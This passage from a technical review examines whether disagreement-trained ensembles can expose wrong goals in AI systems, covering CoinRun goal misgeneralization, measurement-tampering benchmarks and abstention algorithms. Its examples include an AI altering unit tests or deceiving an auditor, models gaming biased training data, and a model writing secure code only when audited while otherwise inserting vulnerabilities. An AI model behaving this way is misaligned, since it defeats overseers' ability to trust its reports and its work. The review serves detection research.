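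*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) identifies a problem in how critics are trained. The number of disagreements does not change smoothly, so training minimizes a smooth substitute. The paper proves that with more than two classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute may not maximize the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. The same is true of the substitute used in the test for harmful covariate shift described earlier. Underestimating the discrepancy makes the error bound look better than it is.

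Their replacement penalizes the critic by −log(1 − p(y)), where p(y) is the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer y. They proved that it does not have this flaw. Training with it produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models. But the error bounds still failed more often than they should have for small values of δ.

Marchant and colleagues write that D-BAT's loss lacks such a proof. But when D-BAT's first model assigns probability 1 to its answer, the published formula for the agreement penalty reduces to the new loss, so the proof should cover that case. The paper does not make this connection. Nor does the connection show which loss works best in practice, since Rosenfeld and Garg found smaller discrepancies with D-BAT's loss than with their own.

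None of these improvements extends the bound beyond the sampled inputs, so if deployment inputs differ from them, the bound needs the same extra term as D-BAT's. The method also estimates only how bad a classifier might be and does not provide a better one.

### Refusing to answer where models disagree

A classifier that may refuse some inputs can have a guarantee under almost any shift. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use disagreement for this purpose in an algorithm called Rejectron:

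1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Look for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabeled test inputs.
3. Refuse to answer wherever the two differ.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees on more than a small share ε of the test inputs.

The search is almost the same as D-BAT's and works for almost the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct labeling is in the class of classifiers. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, the correct labeling would fit the training data and disagree with h on those inputs, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

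For n labeled and n unlabeled examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier answers wrongly on at most 2ε of the test distribution and refuses at most ε of the training distribution, where

ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labelings the class can produce. A linear classifier with nine input values has d = 10. With 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the limits are about 20% for errors and 10% for refusals. Deep networks have far larger VC dimensions, so the theorem gives them no useful number. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no algorithm can do much better than an error that shrinks with the square root of d/n.

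The theorem gives no separate limit on how often the algorithm refuses inputs from the test distribution. If that distribution has nothing in common with the training distribution, the algorithm may refuse every test input.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each refusal a fixed cost. Their algorithm chooses refusals to minimize the worst possible loss over all classifiers that fit the training data. If a wrong answer costs 1, the expected loss is at most

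(cost of a refusal) × (total variation distance) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If half of the test inputs are of a kind missing from training and the rest are distributed like the training data, the distance is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1 for each refusal and the same d and n as before, the first term is 0.05 and the second is about 0.004, whereas answering every input could lead to a penalty of 0.5.

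Unlike D-BAT and DivDis, both algorithms train the main classifier before they need any unlabeled inputs. They can therefore use deployment inputs as they arrive, so no one has to predict what those inputs will look like. The inputs must be the ones the system will classify, or come from the same distribution.

Suppose that in the watermark example, which is not from the paper, Rejectron starts with the background classifier and receives the mismatched unlabeled set. The watermark classifier disagrees with it on every input in that set, so Rejectron rejects all inputs on which background and watermark conflict, and then stops. In deployment it answers half of the inputs, and half of those answers are wrong. If the unlabeled inputs came from deployment, the animal classifier would also disagree with some of the remaining answers. Rejectron would then answer only the quarter of inputs on which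 all three features agree, and every answer would be right.

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a way to prepare for several possible test distributions. A user pools unlabeled samples from k of them with samples from the training distribution, then runs the algorithm with an error target k + 1 times as strict. The guarantee then covers each of the k distributions, and therefore any mixture of them, but not a distribution that contains a kind of input missing from all of them. Preparing for four distributions makes the target five times as strict, which requires roughly 25 times as many examples because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

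## Would the method reveal a wrong goal that shows only in deployment?

Disagreement training can expose a wrong goal only if the unlabeled data includes situations where that goal and the intended one lead to different outputs. Researchers have tried the method on a video game and on falsified measurements, and both times the unlabeled data included such situations. Neither test measures what happens when the two goals first lead to different outputs in deployment.

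### An agent that learned to run to the right

An agent can act competently in a new environment and still pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The intended feature, reaching the coin, had been perfectly correlated in training with a spurious one, reaching the end of the level.

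An ensemble of classifiers could learn which game screens earn a reward. To separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, it would need some unlabeled screens where the agent touches a coin partway through a level or stands at the end without one.

A third candidate goal was to reach the end wall. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to screens where the agent was touching the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. If the unlabeled levels moved the coin and the wall together, "reach the wall" would still match "reach the coin" on every screen, as the watermark matched the animal in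 the earlier example.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. These results suggest that levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one need not look much like deployment. But the agents in both studies were rewarded for reaching the moved coins, so the results don't show how much variation an ensemble would need without those rewards.

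### Aligned AI's result on CoinRun

Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, used it on this task. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the end and learns which situations bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, and records the first 50 steps of each. It receives no rewards there.
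3. ACE produces two candidate reward functions. One rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin.
4. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the coin.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

They then tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The "prudent" agent maximizes the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them.

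| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.4% |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.7% |

This is a matched test. The 50 unlabeled levels, the levels for further training and the test levels all had randomly placed coins. Armstrong and colleagues did not have to know that the agent would run to the right, but they did need levels that exposed it. If only 2% of the levels available for exploration had moved coins, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing none. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

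The comparison with the standard agent is also slightly confounded, because only the ACE agent trained on the new kind of level. This extra training was only about 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million training steps, so it may not matter much. Training the standard agent for another 100,000 steps with a reward for moving right would show whether it does. Random variation between test levels accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points, but the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across training runs.

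ACE did not identify the standard agent's goal either. It produced reward functions that fit the training data, any of which might or might not be the goal a particular agent has learned. Armstrong and colleagues found out what the standard agent was doing by watching it jump against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind the agent.

Armstrong said that ACE made good progress with even half as many examples (Kahn, 2023, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*). The company wanted a system to work out the right objective the first time it encounters unfamiliar data. Such a system would not need a separating set collected in advance, but the CoinRun experiment did not test this ability.

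### A wrong goal despite clear rewards

Wrong goals can also come from sources other than ambiguous rewards. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where it earned a reward only for opening chests, which required keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless.

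The training data show that picking up a key earns no reward. Every classifier that fits the rewards would predict this correctly, so an ensemble of such classifiers would not disagree about it, yet the agent still collects too many keys. Retraining the agent on the new mazes might correct this behavior, but the ensemble's disagreement would not be the cause. This limitation follows from the set-up, and nobody seems to have tested it with an ensemble.

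### Detecting falsified measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) report the test closest to language model oversight in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They consider an AI that can make an outcome look good by interfering with its measurements. For example, a coding model might alter the unit tests instead of fixing the program.

The benchmark has a trusted set, where every measurement is accurate, and a harder untrusted set, where some are not. When all the measurements indicate success, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. A detector has to tell these apart without labels for the true outcome in the untrusted set. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

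ACE and DivDis have results on two of the four tasks:

- **Diamond in a Vault** consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" change the contents of a vault. Three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program can fool them by adding a hard rock or replacing the function that prints the contents.
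- **Generated Stories** consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. In some stories, the AI deceives the auditor instead of making the money.

In both tasks, the intended feature is the true outcome, and the spurious feature is whether all measurements are positive. The two features agree throughout the trusted set and conflict on fake positives. Daniels and colleagues used the untrusted set, without its measurements, as the unlabeled set.

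When the measurements conflict with the true outcome, the measurements are almost always positive and the outcome a failure, because a real success nearly always produces positive measurements. Daniels and colleagues therefore had ACE look for only one of the two ways its heads can disagree. This also removes the need for extra labels to select a head, since the head that answers "no" when the two disagree must be the one meant to track the true outcome.

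Probing for evidence of tampering was the most successful method on both tasks. It trains a small classifier on a language model's internal features to distinguish untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from trusted examples. The idea is that failed tampering leaves traces, such as one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, and that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

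In the 2025 tests by Daniels and colleagues, probing scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of probing on the diamonds and clearly beat two simple baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines on both tasks but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Roger and colleagues got 0.95 and 0.86 with the same probing technique, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

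ACE did well given that it had less information than probing, which uses the untrusted measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like ACE could help if an AI is sophisticated enough to never leave traces of failed attempts.

### The unlabeled set already contained the tampering

About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, so the unlabeled set contained the kind of tampering that appeared in the test. ACE's assumed minimum mix rate, 0.1, almost exactly matched the real rate. The test set had a larger share of fake positives, but this does not change the task's difficulty, because the score always compares one real positive with one fake. These results therefore do not measure how ACE performs under an unforeseen shift.

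Roger and colleagues came closer to such a test with their own techniques. They wrote 76 templates for the harder actions in the diamond programs, and each of the eight versions of the dataset left out a random quarter of them. The techniques did about as well on programs built from the omitted templates as on programs built from the others. The test did not include ACE or DivDis, and the omitted actions still involved the same vault and the same three measurements. A harder test could remove a whole type of tampering from the unlabeled set, such as every program that replaces Python's built-in functions, and then test on that type.

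The choice of tasks may also make the methods look better than they are. In 2023, the benchmark's own techniques worked best on the diamond and story tasks. On a third task, judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct, none of them beat the simplest baselines. Daniels and colleagues do not report results for that task.

All the examples were also fixed in advance, so no AI was trying to avoid detection. An AI trained against a detector might switch to forms of tampering that the detector misses. The training itself would then create a mismatch between the unlabeled set and deployment.

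### Ensembles of language models

No published study appears to have trained an ensemble of agents or language models to disagree on one unlabeled set and then tested it on another. The closest work covers only part of this experiment.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models, which score a language model's answers, on the same data. Their scores for identical answers varied substantially, but the training used no disagreement term or unlabeled data. Such variation doesn't show that any model avoids a shortcut the others share.

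*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. In its biased training data, the correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to favor that position instead of the correct answer. Unlabeled questions with the options shuffled would distinguish choosing option A from choosing the correct answer, and anyone who suspected the problem could make them in minutes. The study did not train an ensemble to disagree.

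### When no available input separates two models

Marks (2024) describes a harder case in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviorally identical on a distribution if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x drawn from it. In this case, only one of the two works as intended, and the task is to find out which.

Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the relaxed version, developers have unlabeled inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the hard version, they have no such inputs from the task. The tampering benchmark and any task on which DivDis, D-BAT or ACE can be expected to work belong to the relaxed version. Marks prefers progress on the hard version because developers may not have many inputs in practice on which the classifiers disagree.

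Disagreement training cannot solve the hard version, for the same reason it could not separate the animal from the watermark. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related general result, that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

Marks concludes that developers must examine how the models reach their answers. In a demonstration, Marks and colleagues trained a small language model to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62% of the time. The researchers found the 67 internal features that contributed most to its answers, judged 55 of them to be about gender, and switched those off. Accuracy on profession rose to 89%. Retraining the final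 layer on the original biographies raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

One reader objected that the tool for finding these features was trained on a large general collection of text, which probably includes female professors and male nurses. If so, the demonstration is closer to the relaxed version. Marks replied that the features would probably be just as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. Another reader suggested using DivDis to sort the features automatically, but DivDis would need some unlabeled biographies in which gender and profession conflict.

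Marks expects that examining internal features will fail to distinguish a model that reports what is true from one that reports what intelligent people believe, because the features for the two ideas could be as hard to tell apart as the models. Marks considers the technique more promising for measurement tampering, since a classifier that relies on the cameras has to represent them.

### Building the missing inputs

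Developers can search for inputs that separate the intended goal from a wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The method doesn't require advance knowledge of the wrong goal or of the levels that would reveal it, but it does assume that developers can train on such levels once they find them and that the reward there is reliable. The paper argues that simulators and generative models make a very wide range of situations available, but acknowledges that other assumptions may be necessary if no level accessible before deployment separates the goals.

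Disagreement training cannot relax the first assumption, but it could relax the second, because it needs no rewards on the separating levels until someone selects a head.

This reply is convincing for CoinRun, where a level generator can put the coin anywhere, but weaker when nobody has thought of the right thing to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. A generator that only moved yellow lines around the maze would never have presented that choice.

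Roger and colleagues suggest producing examples of measurement tampering deliberately, either by having people write cases of partial tampering or by training a model to tamper in a safer environment. The partial cases would suit probing, which learns from contradictory measurements, but would help ACE little. If one of three measurements reveals the theft, "all measurements are positive" and "the diamond is there" are both false, so the two features agree. ACE needs examples in which the tampering succeeds completely, which Roger and colleagues think may be too difficult for people to write.

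### Tests as a feature that changes in deployment

A model can use whether a situation looks like a test as a feature. That feature may change only in deployment, and the change is especially hard to build into an unlabeled set. Marks gives the example of a model that writes secure code when it expects a close audit and otherwise inserts hidden vulnerabilities.

If all the labeled and unlabeled inputs come from recognizable tests, the rules "write secure code" and "write secure code during tests" give the same answer on every input, so disagreement training cannot separate them. Adding inputs from real use would include cases where the two rules can differ, but it would also let ensemble members disagree just by recognizing where an input came from, as with the blue-tinted photographs. The most useful unlabeled inputs would be tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and developers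 would need a way to check that it can't.
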